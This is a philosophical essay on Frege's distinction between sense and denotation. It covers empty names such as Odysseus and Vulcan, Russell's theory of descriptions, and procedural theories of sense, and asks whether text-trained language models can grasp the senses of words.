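# Sense without denotation: Frege's distinction and whether language models understand words

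## Sense, denotation and what a language model does with words

In the philosophy of language, a word's denotation is the thing it picks out in the world, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. The German mathematician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) drew this distinction in the early 1890s. Earlier, the Port-Royal Logic had paired "comprehension" with "denotation", and John Stuart Mill had paired "connotation" with "denotation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* notes. But most later work, including a recent argument about computers, starts from Frege's version.

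A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. In the original design, the training data contain only words, not the things the words are about. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether a program trained this way could have the sense of a word without its denotation, and whether that would count as understanding the word.

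### The puzzle about Venus

Venus shines before sunrise for part of its cycle and after sunset for another part, and people called it "the morning star" and "the evening star" before anyone knew they were the same planet. A person who knows no astronomy learns something when told that the morning star is the evening star, but learns nothing when told that the morning star is the morning star. Yet both sentences seem to express the same fact, that Venus is Venus.

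Frege opens *On Sense and Reference* (1892) with the general form of this puzzle. A statement of the form a = a holds a priori, so nobody needs to look at the world to establish it, while a statement of the form a = b can be a discovery. If identity is a relation between objects, it is hard to see how the two could differ, since a true a = b relates one object to itself, just as a = a does. Frege had earlier treated identity as a relation between signs, so that a = b means "the names 'a' and 'b' stand for the same thing". In the 1892 paper he rejects this view because anyone may use any sign for anything, so a = b would report a decision about words, not a discovery like the astronomers'.

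The University of Washington lecture notes *Frege* sharpen the objection with the example of Otto, who speaks German but no English. Otto knows that der Morgenstern is der Abendstern, but he knows nothing about the English phrases "the morning star" and "the evening star". So the English sentence that translates what he knows cannot be a statement about those two phrases.

Frege's answer is that a name has, besides the object it denotes, a sense, "wherein the mode of presentation is contained". He gives an example from geometry. Let a, b and c be the lines that join each corner of a triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side. All three meet in one point. "The intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" both denote that point, but they present it in different ways, and it takes a proof to show that the point is the same. The two names for Venus likewise have one denotation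 and two senses, which is why the identity can be both true and informative.

In *Frege's Contribution to Philosophy of Language*, Heck and May explain why Frege, a mathematician, cared about this puzzle. He wanted to derive arithmetic from logic, so he needed equations to be identities that are still informative. Heck and May also point out that the puzzle extends beyond the contrast between a = a and a = b. Neither 2⁴ = 4² nor 4 × 4 = 4² is trivial, and replacing 2⁴ with 4 × 4, another name for 16, turns the first equation into the second, yet Frege holds that the two express different thoughts.

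The German word for the object is *Bedeutung*, which English translators often render as "reference". Edward Zalta, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gottlob Frege*, prefers "denotation". People use words to refer to things, whereas Frege's *Bedeutung* is a relation between an expression and an object that doesn't involve a person. "Denotation" is therefore useful when a machine may have produced the words, because it leaves open what, if anything, a speaker has to contribute.

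### The Moon through a telescope

The sense of a name is easy to confuse with the mental picture a person connects with it, which Frege calls an idea. Frege's example is "Bucephalus", the name of Alexander the Great's horse, which may call up one idea in someone who paints, another in someone who rides and a third in someone who studies animals. Each idea belongs to one person and changes from one occasion to the next, and nobody can compare two people's ideas directly. But all three people can share the sense of the name.

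Frege compares denotation, sense and idea to what is involved when someone looks at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the denotation, the image the lens projects inside the telescope to the sense, and the image on the observer's retina to the idea. The image in the telescope is one-sided, since it depends on where the telescope stands, but it is still objective, because several people could use it. Each of them would have a separate retinal image.

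Although senses are public, Frege concedes in a footnote that they may differ between speakers. One speaker might take the sense of "Aristotle" to be "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great", another might take it to be "the teacher of Alexander the Great who was born in Stagira", and only the first would learn anything from "Aristotle was born in Stagira". Frege tolerates such differences in ordinary talk so long as both speakers denote the same man, but not in a proof, where a shift of sense halfway through would leave it unclear what had been proved. Heck and May take his considered view to be that people who attach different senses to a name are, strictly, speaking slightly different languages. This matters when asking whether a machine has "the" sense of a name, because two competent humans might not attach exactly the same sense to it either.

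Frege says very little about what a sense is. Older commentators read him as holding that the sense of a name is a description, a condition that an object must meet to be the name's denotation. Heck and May think this is a misreading. Frege's examples are mostly descriptions, which shows that a mode of presentation can be a description, but not that it must be. On their account, the notion of sense gets its content from its role in the theory. If that is right, the only way to judge whether part of a computer program counts as a sense is to ask whether it plays that role, because there is no independent specification of a sense to compare it with.

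### What senses do

One role of a name's sense is to determine its denotation. The University of Washington notes compare a sense to a route and a denotation to a destination. Many routes can lead to the same place, but each leads to at most one, and nobody can recover the route from the destination alone. If s(a) is the sense of a name and d(a) is its denotation, then s(a) = s(b) implies d(a) = d(b), but the converse fails. An expression can also have a sense without a denotation. "The least rapidly convergent series" has a sense but denotes nothing, because for every convergent series there is another that converges more slowly. Frege treats names from fiction, such as "Odysseus", similarly.

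Heck and May distinguish two readings of the claim that sense determines denotation. The weaker one is just the conditional above. The stronger one adds that a name denotes what it does *because* it has the sense it has. They find no convincing evidence that Frege held the stronger view. The difference matters for machines, since the weaker reading allows something else, such as a name's history, to explain why it denotes what it does. But even on the weaker reading, if a program's word "Venus" had exactly the sense that an astronomer's word has, it would have to denote Venus too. The phrase "sense without denotation" could therefore describe the program's word only if that word had a different sense, one that picks out nothing.

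Whole sentences also have senses and denotations. If "evening star" replaces "morning star" in "The morning star is a body illuminated by the Sun", the parts of the sentence still denote the same things. Yet someone who did not know that the two names denote the same body could believe one sentence and reject the other. The sentences therefore differ in sense, and Frege calls the sense of a sentence a thought. He means what two people have in common when one asserts the Pythagorean theorem and the other doubts it, not an episode in somebody's head.

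The sentence remains true after the substitution. Frege therefore takes the truth value of a sentence, true or false, to be its denotation. This follows fairly directly from the principle that the denotation of a whole depends on the denotations of its parts, though it has the odd result that all true sentences denote the same thing. Frege adds that someone can grasp a thought without taking a view on its truth. To judge is to go on from the thought to its truth value, and people care whether the names in a sentence denote anything because they care whether the sentence is true.

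Reported speech seems to violate the principle that swapping words with the same denotation cannot change whether a sentence is true. Cicero and Tully were the same man, but if Jane said that Cicero was a Roman orator, it may still be false that she said that Tully was a Roman orator, since she may never have heard the second name. Frege replies that after "said that" or "believes that", a word denotes its usual sense instead of its usual object. "Cicero" and "Tully" differ in sense, so the swap does change a denotation and the principle stands. The University of Washington notes call this theory extremely artificial, because "Cicero" seems to pick out the same Roman inside and outside such reports. Even readers who agree can use the underlying observation as a test, since handling belief reports correctly requires distinguishing two names that are interchangeable nearly everywhere else.

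Frege's senses have little to do with the senses in a dictionary. A dictionary lists at least two senses for "bank", the financial kind and the river kind. These are lexical senses, separate meanings that share a spelling and typically have separate denotations. "The morning star" and "the evening star", by contrast, are two expressions that denote one thing and present it differently. A program that never confuses a riverbank with a lender has distinguished some lexical senses, but it may or may not have anything like a sense of Frege's kind.

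### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens rather than directly on words. Software first cuts the text into these tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In an example from the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), one such scheme cuts the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer" by splitting "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" and keeping the other words whole. The cuts need not follow meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) mentions that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, processes "940" as one token and "941" as two, "9" and "41".

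Each token then gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. The idea behind the vectors is older than the models. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that a word is known by the company it keeps. The simplest method is to count how often a word appears near other words. In the textbook's example, "cherry" appears 442 times near "pie" and twice near "computer", and "strawberry" shows a similar pattern. With these counts as coordinates, the vectors for the two fruits point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Later systems such as word2vec (2013) learned shorter vectors by predicting neighbouring words instead of counting them.

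These older vectors were static, so "bank" had one vector that blended the lender and the riverside. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) lists this among the defects that present models repair. Nearly all present models use a design called the transformer, which recomputes every token's vector at each layer based on the tokens around it. It does this through a mechanism called attention. The model scores how relevant each of the other available tokens is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. In models that generate text, only earlier tokens are available. The token "bank" gets a different vector after "the swimmer sat on the river" than after "she took the money to the".

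Where do all the numbers come from? The model starts with more or less arbitrary ones. During training it receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, the output might be 0.01, 0.1 and 0.89. An algorithm compares this with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the right token would have scored higher. This happens over and over, on a large share of the text on the internet. What the model comes to approximate is the probability of a whole text, broken into steps:

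P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. To generate text, the program draws a token from the final distribution, appends it and runs again. Chatbot developers add further rounds of training, for instance on which answers human raters prefer.

Nothing in the basic procedure compares the word "Venus" with Venus. The model is corrected only by more text. But correct prediction can require a lot of the model. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives the example of a missing token in a geometrical argument. The surrounding paragraph does not settle which point the text means, but a reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be almost certain. The paper concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction necessarily has some sort of understanding. The example does show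 that counting nearby words is not enough, but whether to call the ability it requires "understanding" is disputed.

Most of that dispute has been about text-only models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), for example, argues that because models are trained purely on text, they have no information about the things words denote. Opinion in the field was already split in 2022, when about half of the language-processing researchers in a survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues agreed that a text-only model could in some non-trivial sense understand language. Leading systems now take images as well as text, and they run programs, search the web and operate other software. An agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it is corrected by the result of its own action rather than by a written source. Still, the same textbook points out that such feedback reaches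 the model mostly as more text, and it reports no known study that tests whether acting in this way changes the model's representations. Text-only models therefore remain the simpler case to argue about, though conclusions about them do not automatically apply to their successors.

### Three places to look for a sense

The question of whether a language model has senses could be about the sentences it prints. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) imagine a user who asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and gets the reply "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Setting aside whether Claude itself means anything by this string, they conclude that it has its ordinary English meaning and expresses a truth. They regard this as a low bar that requires no mind or intentions in the machine. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*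 reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that what an expression means on a given occasion depends on a speaker's intentions, which models lack.

The question could also concern the model's internal vectors. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) finds similarities between a model's vector space and Frege's sense. This version of the question requires different evidence, because one has to examine the model's internal states to find out what they respond to. Showing that they correspond to something in the world is not enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that two models can have similarly arranged internal states that are sensitive to different properties of their input.

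The question could also be whether a model grasps the senses of words. A printed encyclopedia is full of sentences that express thoughts, but it grasps none of them, so meaningful output would not settle whether a model understands. A suitable internal state would not settle it either without further argument, because storing a sense may be different from grasping it.

In 1892 Frege says only that everybody sufficiently familiar with a language grasps the senses of its names. He says more in his 1918 essay "Thoughts", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* discusses at length. There he says that thoughts are neither physical things nor contents of anyone's mind. To grasp one, a thinker must have something in consciousness that is "aimed at the thought", which requires a special mental capacity, "the power of thinking". He argues that sense impressions are not sufficient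 even for seeing an object, since a being that had only impressions would stay shut up in its inner world. By that argument, adding a camera to a language model would not be enough to enable it to grasp thoughts. But Frege also allows that something non-sensible might "perhaps" enable us to grasp thoughts without sense impressions. If so, a system that has only ever received text might grasp them too, provided it had the power of thinking, but Frege offers no test for that power.

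## Odysseus and other names that denote nothing

Frege thought that some human words have sense without denotation. If he was right, it is easier to believe that a machine's words might too.

Frege's cleanest example in *On Sense and Reference* is "the least rapidly convergent series". A series is a sum of infinitely many terms, and it converges if the running total settles on a finite number. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … converges to 1, and after n terms it is still short of 1 by 1/2ⁿ. We can build a slower series by choosing terms so that the shortfall at each step is the square root of the old one. Its first two terms are 1 − 1/√2 and 1/√2 − 1/2, and it also converges to 1. After ten terms, the old series is short by 1/1024 and the new one by 1/32, and the ratio between the two shortfalls grows without limit. The same method works on any convergent series of positive terms, so there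 is no slowest one. A reader has to understand the phrase to follow this proof that it denotes nothing, which is a good reason to think that it has a sense.

Frege's literary example is the sentence "Odysseus was set ashore at Ithaca while sound asleep". People who hear the *Odyssey* understand it, and while they are enjoying the poem they don't care whether Odysseus existed. Frege wishes there were a special term for signs meant to have only a sense, such as an actor's words on stage. But calling the sentence true or false means affirming or denying the predicate of whoever the name "Odysseus" denotes. If the name denotes nobody, the sentence still expresses a thought, but the thought has no truth value. Frege adds that the thought is the same whether or not the name denotes anyone.

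Nineteenth-century astronomers gave the name "Vulcan" to a planet that does not exist. Mercury's orbit drifts slightly in a way they could not explain, and in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter closer to the Sun was pulling on it. The same method had worked in 1846, when he used the orbit of Uranus to predict where to find Neptune. Observers searched for Vulcan, but there was no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the drift without one. Dumitru and Kroon (2008), in *What to Say When There Is Nothing to Talk About*, count Vulcan among the many failed posits of the period's science. On Frege's theory, "Vulcan is at least 1000 miles in diameter" has the same status as the sentence about Odysseus, even though the people who said such things were doing astronomy rather than telling a story.

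Frege considers names that denote nothing a fault of language. Even mathematical notation shares it, because mathematicians write down divergent series as though they stood for something. He proposes stipulating that every divergent series stands for 0. In a logically perfect language, nobody may introduce a name without securing a denotation for it. He also warns that expressions like "the will of the people", which has no generally accepted denotation, lend themselves to demagogic abuse at least as easily as ambiguous ones do.

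In an unpublished "Logic" of 1897, excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege sounds harsher. He suggests the term "mock thoughts" for fiction and writes that a sense that is not true is "either false or fictitious", generally the latter if the sentence contains a "mock proper name". The philosophers Gareth Evans and John McDowell took his considered view to be that an empty name has no sense and that a sentence containing one only seems to express a thought. Fitch and Nelson (2013), in *Evans on Frege*, reply that in the same passage Frege writes of the name "William Tell" that "we cannot deny it a sense". They also cite a footnote in which he makes an exception for indirect speech. "Joey believes that William Tell shot an apple off his son's head" can apparently be true, and it could not be if there were no thought for Joey to believe. Their argument that Frege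 counts mock thoughts as false is weaker, because the sentence they quote contrasts the fictitious with the false. Still, the text mostly supports them, and in 1906 Frege again wrote that it makes no difference to the thought whether the parts of the sentence denote anything.

### Russell and the King of France

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, argued that Frege was wrong. He objected that Frege's theory ought to make "the King of France is bald" nonsense, whereas it is "plainly false". This is a little unfair, since a sentence that has a sense but no truth value is not nonsense. Russell has a better example, in which he imagines the King in *The Tempest* saying that Ferdinand is "my only son" if he has survived the shipwreck. If Ferdinand has drowned, "my only son" denotes nobody. On Frege's principles, that one empty part should deprive the whole sentence of a truth value, but what the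 King said is still true.

Russell's solution is to deny that the troublesome phrase is a unit. "The present King of France is bald" amounts to the claim that one and only one thing is at present King of France, and that thing is bald. With K for "is at present King of France" and B for "is bald":

∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

This is false, because nothing satisfies K. The phrase "the present King of France" does not appear in the analysis, and Russell concludes that it never had a meaning by itself. If so, the phrase is not an example of sense without denotation, because it has no sense. The analysis also deals with the puzzle that the King appears neither on a list of bald things nor on a list of things that are not bald. "The present King of France is not bald" can mean that there is exactly one such king and he is not bald, which is false, or that it is not the case both that there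 is exactly one such king and that he is bald, which is true.

Frege had considered something like this thirteen years earlier and rejected it. His example was "Whoever discovered the elliptic form of the planetary orbits died in misery", which is about Kepler. If part of the sentence's meaning were that somebody made the discovery, then denying it would mean saying that either the discoverer did not die in misery or there was no discoverer. Frege thought this was plainly not what people mean. Someone who denies that Kepler died in misery takes Kepler's existence for granted just as much as someone who asserts it. Russell can reply that the either-or denial is one of two readings, but ordinary usage does not decide between them. In *Austerity and openness*, the philosopher Mark Sainsbury, who has his own reasons for wanting such distinctions, concedes that speakers don't reliably mark them.

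A more serious difficulty is that Russell's method needs a description to work on, and "Odysseus" and "Vulcan" are not descriptions. They may abbreviate descriptions, but it is hard to say which ones. Barker (2007), reviewing Sainsbury's *Reference without Referents*, reports Sainsbury's dilemma on this point. An astronomer might connect "Vulcan" with a pull on Mercury and a newspaper reader might connect it with a planet near the Sun, in which case they share no public meaning for the name. Alternatively, everyone might connect it with a description about the word itself, such as "the thing people call 'Vulcan'", but that thought is too sophisticated to attribute to every speaker who can use a name. The dilemma is less serious for "Vulcan", whose users largely did share a description, than for "Odysseus".

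### Senses that depend on their objects

McDowell agrees that names are not descriptions, and partly for this reason he denies that they can be empty. To state the sense of a name without describing anything, he uses the name again. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are the traditional names for Venus in the evening and in the morning, so "'Hesperus' stands for Hesperus" and "'Hesperus' stands for Phosphorus" are both true. But only the first helps an interpreter work out that a person who says "Hesperus is visible" has said that Hesperus is visible. Two names can therefore differ in sense even if neither has an associated description. This method fails for "Vulcan", since "'Vulcan' stands for Vulcan" is true only if Vulcan exists.

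McDowell also has a reason to welcome this result. Suppose a person looks at a star and thinks that it is bright. He argues that if she could have had exactly the same thought with no star there, the star is before her mind "only by proxy". He prefers to say that the thought depends on the star. If there is no star, there is only "a gap" where a thought about it seemed to be, and she may not notice the gap. *The Varieties of Reference*, a London Review of Books review of Evans's book of that title, describes someone who hallucinates a ball and seems to himself to have had a thought about a particular ball, when there was no such thought to be had.

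Evans allowed an exception for names introduced by a description. Suppose people agree to call whoever invented the zip "Julius". If a committee invented it, "Julius" denotes nobody, but Evans held that people can still understand the name because the description fixes what it is supposed to denote, as Sainsbury explains in *Names in free logical truth theory*. According to Dumitru and Kroon, Evans would not count "Vulcan" as genuinely intelligible, even though it looks like another such name.

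This is hard to accept. Le Verrier arrived at Neptune in 1846 and Vulcan in 1859 by the same kind of reasoning, and both times other astronomers understood him well enough to know where to point their telescopes. It would be odd if he had been thinking in the first case and only seeming to think in the second. People can also report what he believed about Vulcan, and if such reports are true, he believed something. McDowell's answer is that a person who says "This man is saying that Mumbo-Jumbo brings thunder" is merely playing along with a deluded speaker. Sainsbury gives a report that doesn't fit this explanation. Jill is in hospital under medication, and someone says of her, "Hallucinating a heavenly body, she said that it was a planet". The person reporting this is not playing along with Jill and has nothing to retract.

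If Evans and McDowell are nevertheless right, a language model whose word "Venus" denoted nothing would also lack the kind of sense the word has for an astronomer.

### Names that people understand anyway

Sainsbury keeps McDowell's way of stating senses and drops the ban on empty names. His rule for "Vulcan" is:

For all x, "Vulcan" refers to x if and only if x = Vulcan.

Nothing is Vulcan and "Vulcan" refers to nothing, so both sides of the rule are false of everything. The two sides therefore agree, and the rule is true. In classical logic it would still follow that Vulcan exists, because classical logic assumes that every name denotes something. Sainsbury therefore uses negative free logic, which drops that assumption and counts every simple sentence with an empty name as false. This makes "Vulcan is at least 1000 miles in diameter" false, where Frege found no truth value, and "Vulcan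 does not exist" true. A speaker who understands a name grasps the condition something must meet to be its denotation. A name can have such a condition even if nothing meets it, just as a sentence can be meaningful without being true.

Sainsbury still disagrees with Frege, who held that the thought about Odysseus is the same whether or not Odysseus existed. On Sainsbury's view, an empty name could not have had the content it has if it had denoted something, and a name with a bearer could not have had its content without one. So the astronomer's "Venus" could not have had the same sense without the planet. A machine might understand an empty name "Venus", but it would be a different name from the astronomer's.

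Dumitru and Kroon question how Sainsbury's account handles the sentences people use to explain claims of nonexistence. Someone who says that Vulcan does not exist might add that it was a planet posited to explain certain astronomical phenomena. This is no more contentious than the denial, and it helps to explain why the denial is true. But negative free logic makes it false, because it is a simple affirmative claim containing an empty name. The same logic makes "Vulcan is not a planet" true for exactly the reason that "Vulcan does not exist" is true, which also seems wrong. Sainsbury can say that some such sentences carry a silent prefix, such as "in the fiction", as he does for Sherlock Holmes, but Dumitru and Kroon doubt that this works in general.

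Another worry is that the rule for "Vulcan" remains true if "x = Pegasus" replaces "x = Vulcan" on the right-hand side, since nothing is Pegasus either. Sainsbury would not accept the new version as giving the sense of "Vulcan", just as McDowell would not accept "'Hesperus' stands for Phosphorus". But then something about how people use the name has to explain why only one of these true rules gives its sense. According to Sainsbury, a newcomer joins the practice of using a name by intending to use it for whatever the people around her use it for. If they use it for nothing, she has nothing to get wrong, and Barker finds the account deficient here.

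None of these objections shows that empty names are unintelligible. Sainsbury admits that the case for his logic is not decisive and rests on how natural it is to suppose that people who use such names really are thinking something. That seems a reasonable basis. Even Evans grants that "Julius" can be intelligible without denoting anything, so a language can contain at least some names that have sense but no denotation.

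### From one empty name to all of them

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* notes that for Frege a word may have a sense but no reference, and lists this among the features that a model's vector space shares with Fregean sense. But the same paper holds that text-based models lack reference altogether. If so, they are a much more extreme case than Frege's examples, which are empty expressions in languages where most other words denote something.

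The step from local to global emptiness is not valid as it stands. Any one banknote might be a forgery, but it does not follow that all of them might be, since a forger needs genuine notes to imitate. If D(w) means that the word w denotes something, and ◇ means "it is possible that", then

∀w ◇¬D(w) does not entail ◇∀w ¬D(w).

The familiar examples are all explained using words that do denote. People explain "Vulcan" by mentioning Mercury and the Sun, and "Julius" by mentioning the zip. The phrase "the slowest-converging series" uses ordinary mathematical words. Homer does explain some empty names using others, since Odysseus is the husband of Penelope and the father of Telemachus, but "husband" and "father" are not empty. For Frege, predicates denote concepts, so only the name is empty in "Vulcan is a planet". Russell's analysis doesn't help here, because it removes an empty phrase but still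 relies on the meanings of the remaining words. He says in the same article that "all thinking has to start from acquaintance", by which he means direct awareness of something.

Frege considers the possibility that no name denotes anything, imagining an idealist or sceptic who asks how he knows that any name does. He replies that speakers intend to talk about the Moon and not about their idea of it, but he leaves the possibility open without arguing for it, saying that whether they are "always mistaken" in presupposing a denotation "need not be answered here".

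One could argue on his behalf that if the thought about Odysseus is the same whether or not the name denotes anyone, then perhaps one could remove the denotations of a language's words one at a time without changing any thought. But the case of Odysseus supports this only while the rest of the language stays as it is. The argument assumes that removing the thousandth denotation changes as little as removing the first, which is what it is supposed to prove.

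The opposing argument also has a gap. A reader who learns the name "Odysseus" from the words "king of Ithaca" uses what those words mean to her, and Frege says that only the sense of a part, not its denotation, contributes to the sense of the whole. The explaining words do denote something, but their denotation may not be what makes the explanation work. Formal logic does not exclude the global case either. García Ramírez (2016), in *No Reference Without Referents*, points out that Sainsbury's logic allows for an empty domain, in which there is nothing for a name to denote. But then every simple sentence containing a name is false, and any name could replace any other in Sainsbury's rules without making them untrue. The logic's consistency does not explain how anyone could understand such a language, or what would make two of its names differ in sense.

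A defender of the global claim has to explain what gives a word like "planet" its sense when no word in the language denotes anything. If it gets its sense from other words, the defender also has to explain how those words got theirs. If senses come from the role words play in inference, the defender still has to show that playing such a role amounts to presenting something in a certain way, even though nothing is ever presented. The explanation also can't depend on the denotations of words in the language the defender uses to state it. Someone who says that the machine's word "Vulcan" means a planet near the Sun is using "planet" and "the Sun", which do denote things in English.

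## Two designs that give a computer senses: procedures and concept networks

Long before large language models, researchers proposed two ways for a computer to have senses. In one, the sense of an expression is a procedure for finding its denotation, and in the other, it is a node in a network of concepts. Both proposals specify what is in the machine, so we can check how much their senses depend on words that denote something.

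### Sense as a procedure

Michael Dummett, one of Frege's best-known interpreters, suggested that the sense of a name might be related to its denotation "as a programme to its execution". Someone who grasps the sense of "the morning star" would then have a method for finding a planet, and someone who grasps the sense of "the evening star" would have a different one. Two methods can lead to the same planet without anyone noticing, so the suggestion explains why it was a discovery that the morning star is the evening star.

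Gareth Evans objected that this is not Frege's view. For Evans, a sense is a way of thinking about an object, whereas Dummett turns it into a method for determining which object it is. Evans called Dummett's position "ideal verificationism", presumably because the methods may be beyond what any human could carry out, and he found "scant evidence" for it in Frege. He is probably right about Frege, whose phrase "the intersection of a and b" presents a point but includes no instruction to draw lines. But the proposal doesn't depend on Frege having held it. If the notion of sense gets its content from the role it plays, as Heck and May think, then a procedure that plays this role has a good claim to be a sense.

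Moschovakis, in *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*, turned Dummett's comparison into a mathematical theory. His first example is the formula

(∀x)(∃y)R(x, y) ∨ (∃z)Q(z)

Suppose it is about three people, Ann, Ben and Cora, and that R(x, y) means that x admires y and Q(z) means that z is a pilot. In English, the formula then reads "Everyone admires someone, or someone is a pilot". With these interpretations, Moschovakis's procedure for finding its truth value runs as follows:

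1. Carry out steps 2 and 4. If either gives "true", the answer is "true". If both give "false", it is "false".
2. Carry out step 3 for each person x. The result is "true" if step 3 gave "true" every time, and "false" if it gave "false" at least once.
3. For the given x, check each person y to see whether x admires y. One success is enough for "true", and the result is "false" if every check fails.
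4. Check each person z to see whether z is a pilot. Again, one success is enough for "true".

Suppose Ann admires Ben, Ben admires Cora, Cora admires nobody, and Ben is a pilot. Step 3 gives "true" for Ann and Ben and "false" for Cora, so step 2 gives "false". Step 4 finds Ben, so step 1 gives "true". Moschovakis identifies the sense of the sentence with the algorithm and its denotation with the value the algorithm computes. If the domain were infinite, no machine could finish step 4. He accepts this because he thinks anyone who understands "someone" already understands that step's instruction.

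The theory is better than some others at telling sentences with different senses apart. Rudolf Carnap and Richard Montague treated the sense of a sentence as a function that gives its truth value in each possible world. "1 + 0 = 1" and "There are infinitely many primes" are presumably true in every possible world, so on that account they have the same sense, which is absurd. The algorithmic theory gives them different senses, because checking one sum is a different algorithm from searching for ever larger primes. It also settles some cases that Frege leaves unclear. "A and B" has the same sense as "B and A", but "not not A" has a more complex sense than "A", because its algorithm reverses the result twice. Muskens, in *Sense and the Computation of Reference*, develops the same idea with simpler formal tools. He points out that if senses are algorithms, two senses are identical when the algorithms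 are, but he admits that deciding when two algorithms are identical is also a hard problem.

A simpler pair of examples is "2 + 2" and "the square root of 16". To evaluate "2 + 2", a program can start at 2 and count up two steps. To find the square root, it can square 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn until it gets 16. Both programs return 4, but by different steps, and a child who can do one may be unable to do the other. So someone who finds "2 + 2 = 2 + 2" trivial can still learn something from "2 + 2 = √16".

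But a program could also find the square root by making a guess and improving it. Would the phrase "the square root of 16" then have a different sense? Moschovakis can avoid saying that it would, because he derives the algorithm from the form of the expression and treats basic operations as given, however a machine performs them. The American philosopher Patrick Suppes accepts that it would. In *Procedural Semantics*, he holds that the meaning of a word is, in finest detail, a procedure private to each person. He compares two speakers to two programs that always return the same results, although one has 500 lines and takes 95 milliseconds while the other has 550 lines and takes 135. Speakers communicate successfully when the results of their procedures agree closely enough. This is a plausible account of how people manage in conversation, but it gives up the shared sense that Frege wanted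 and leaves something closer to what Frege called an idea.

### Procedures that never return a value

Some procedures have no result. Consider "the least number that is both even and odd", with this rule for finding it:

p(n) = n if n is both even and odd; otherwise p(n) = p(n + 1)

The search starts with p(0). Zero is even but not odd, so the program moves on to 1, which is odd but not even, and so on forever. The phrase has a definite procedure but no value, like Frege's "the least rapidly convergent series".

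Moschovakis's own examples are sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be the sentence "It is not the case that L", a version of the liar paradox, and let T be "It is the case that T", known as the truth-teller. As a procedure, L is the instruction to find the value of L and return the opposite, while T is the instruction to find the value of T and return it unchanged. Each procedure begins by calling itself, so neither ever returns anything. Mathematically, the theory defines the value of each sentence as the least defined solution of an equation, L = ¬L or T = T. Having no value solves both equations. "True" and "false" also solve the second, but having no value is less defined than either. So neither sentence has a truth value, but the two differ in sense because their instructions differ.

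When a description fits nothing, a program can return an error instead of running forever. The error spreads to the rest of the sentence only where the rest needs that part, so "true or error" is true, but "not error" is still an error. Moschovakis calls this the programmer's solution. He asked four friends whether the King of France is bald, and took their answers as support for it. One friend, who knew the literature, answered "Russell thought not", and the other three said that there is no King of France.

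This deals with Russell's example from *The Tempest*. If Ferdinand has drowned, the "if" clause is false. That alone makes the conditional true, so the program never has to find the value of "my only son". One can therefore give up Frege's rule that an empty part leaves the whole sentence without a truth value, and still hold that the part has a sense.

The procedural design makes it easy to understand how a particular expression can have a sense but no denotation. Programmers routinely work with procedures that return nothing, and even a procedure that searches forever consists of meaningful instructions.

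### What the procedures take for granted

Step 4 in the example about Ann, Ben and Cora requires checking who is a pilot, but the algorithm contains no method for doing so. Moschovakis takes relations like "pilot" as given, including whom they are true of, and defines a sentence's sense only relative to a domain of objects with such relations on it. He also distinguishes the algorithm from the text of the program, which he writes "means nothing uninterpreted". The algorithm is what the text expresses once it has an interpretation. On this theory, a computer that stored the four steps as text, with nothing for "admires" and "pilot" to stand for, would have the sentence without its sense.

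In Moschovakis's theory, a basic word may have a "trivial" sense, which its denotation completely determines. "Unicorn" and "griffin" are both true of nothing, so if they were basic words with trivial senses, they would have the same sense. If a basic word stood for no relation at all, not even one that is true of nothing, the procedure would have nothing to check. Moschovakis also allows basic words to have richer senses, but the theory then takes those senses as given too. It explains how to build complex senses from simpler ones and is neutral about where the simpler ones come from.

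Even the difference in sense between the liar and the truth-teller depends on denotation. In a language with only those two sentences, neither would have a truth value, yet they would differ in sense. Their only difference in wording is "not", which in Moschovakis's theory denotes the function that swaps true and false. Without that function, the two sentences would be indistinguishable.

Procedural semantics, the broader view that the meaning of a word is a procedure, also had an opponent in the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who doubted that it explained denotation at all. He attacked it in "Tom Swift and his Procedural Grandmother" (1978). Two years later, *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (Fodor, 1980) clarified the difficulty. On the computational theory of mind, mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties"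 of the representations they work on. They respond to the shape of a symbol and have no access to what it denotes.

Suppes's main example illustrates the principle, although he wrote in defence of procedures. He analyses how a child adds the digits 5, 4 and 7 in a column. The child looks at the top square of a grid, reads the 5 and remembers it, moves down a square and reads the 4, looks up the sum in a memorised table and keeps the 9. The same steps with the 7 give 16, and the child writes the digits of the answer from right to left. A computer could follow these instructions exactly, but they don't depend on the digits denoting numbers and would run the same way if "7" denoted a planet or nothing.

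Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, complains that Fodor refuted idealised versions of what researchers in artificial intelligence claimed and took little interest in their actual programs. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had made a similar complaint in 1978. The complaint has some force, because defenders of procedures often had more than symbol manipulation in mind. Suppes, for example, holds that the meaning of "red" is the procedure he uses for applying the word, and he insists that human procedures are connected to perception and movement in a way that the computer subroutines of his time were not.

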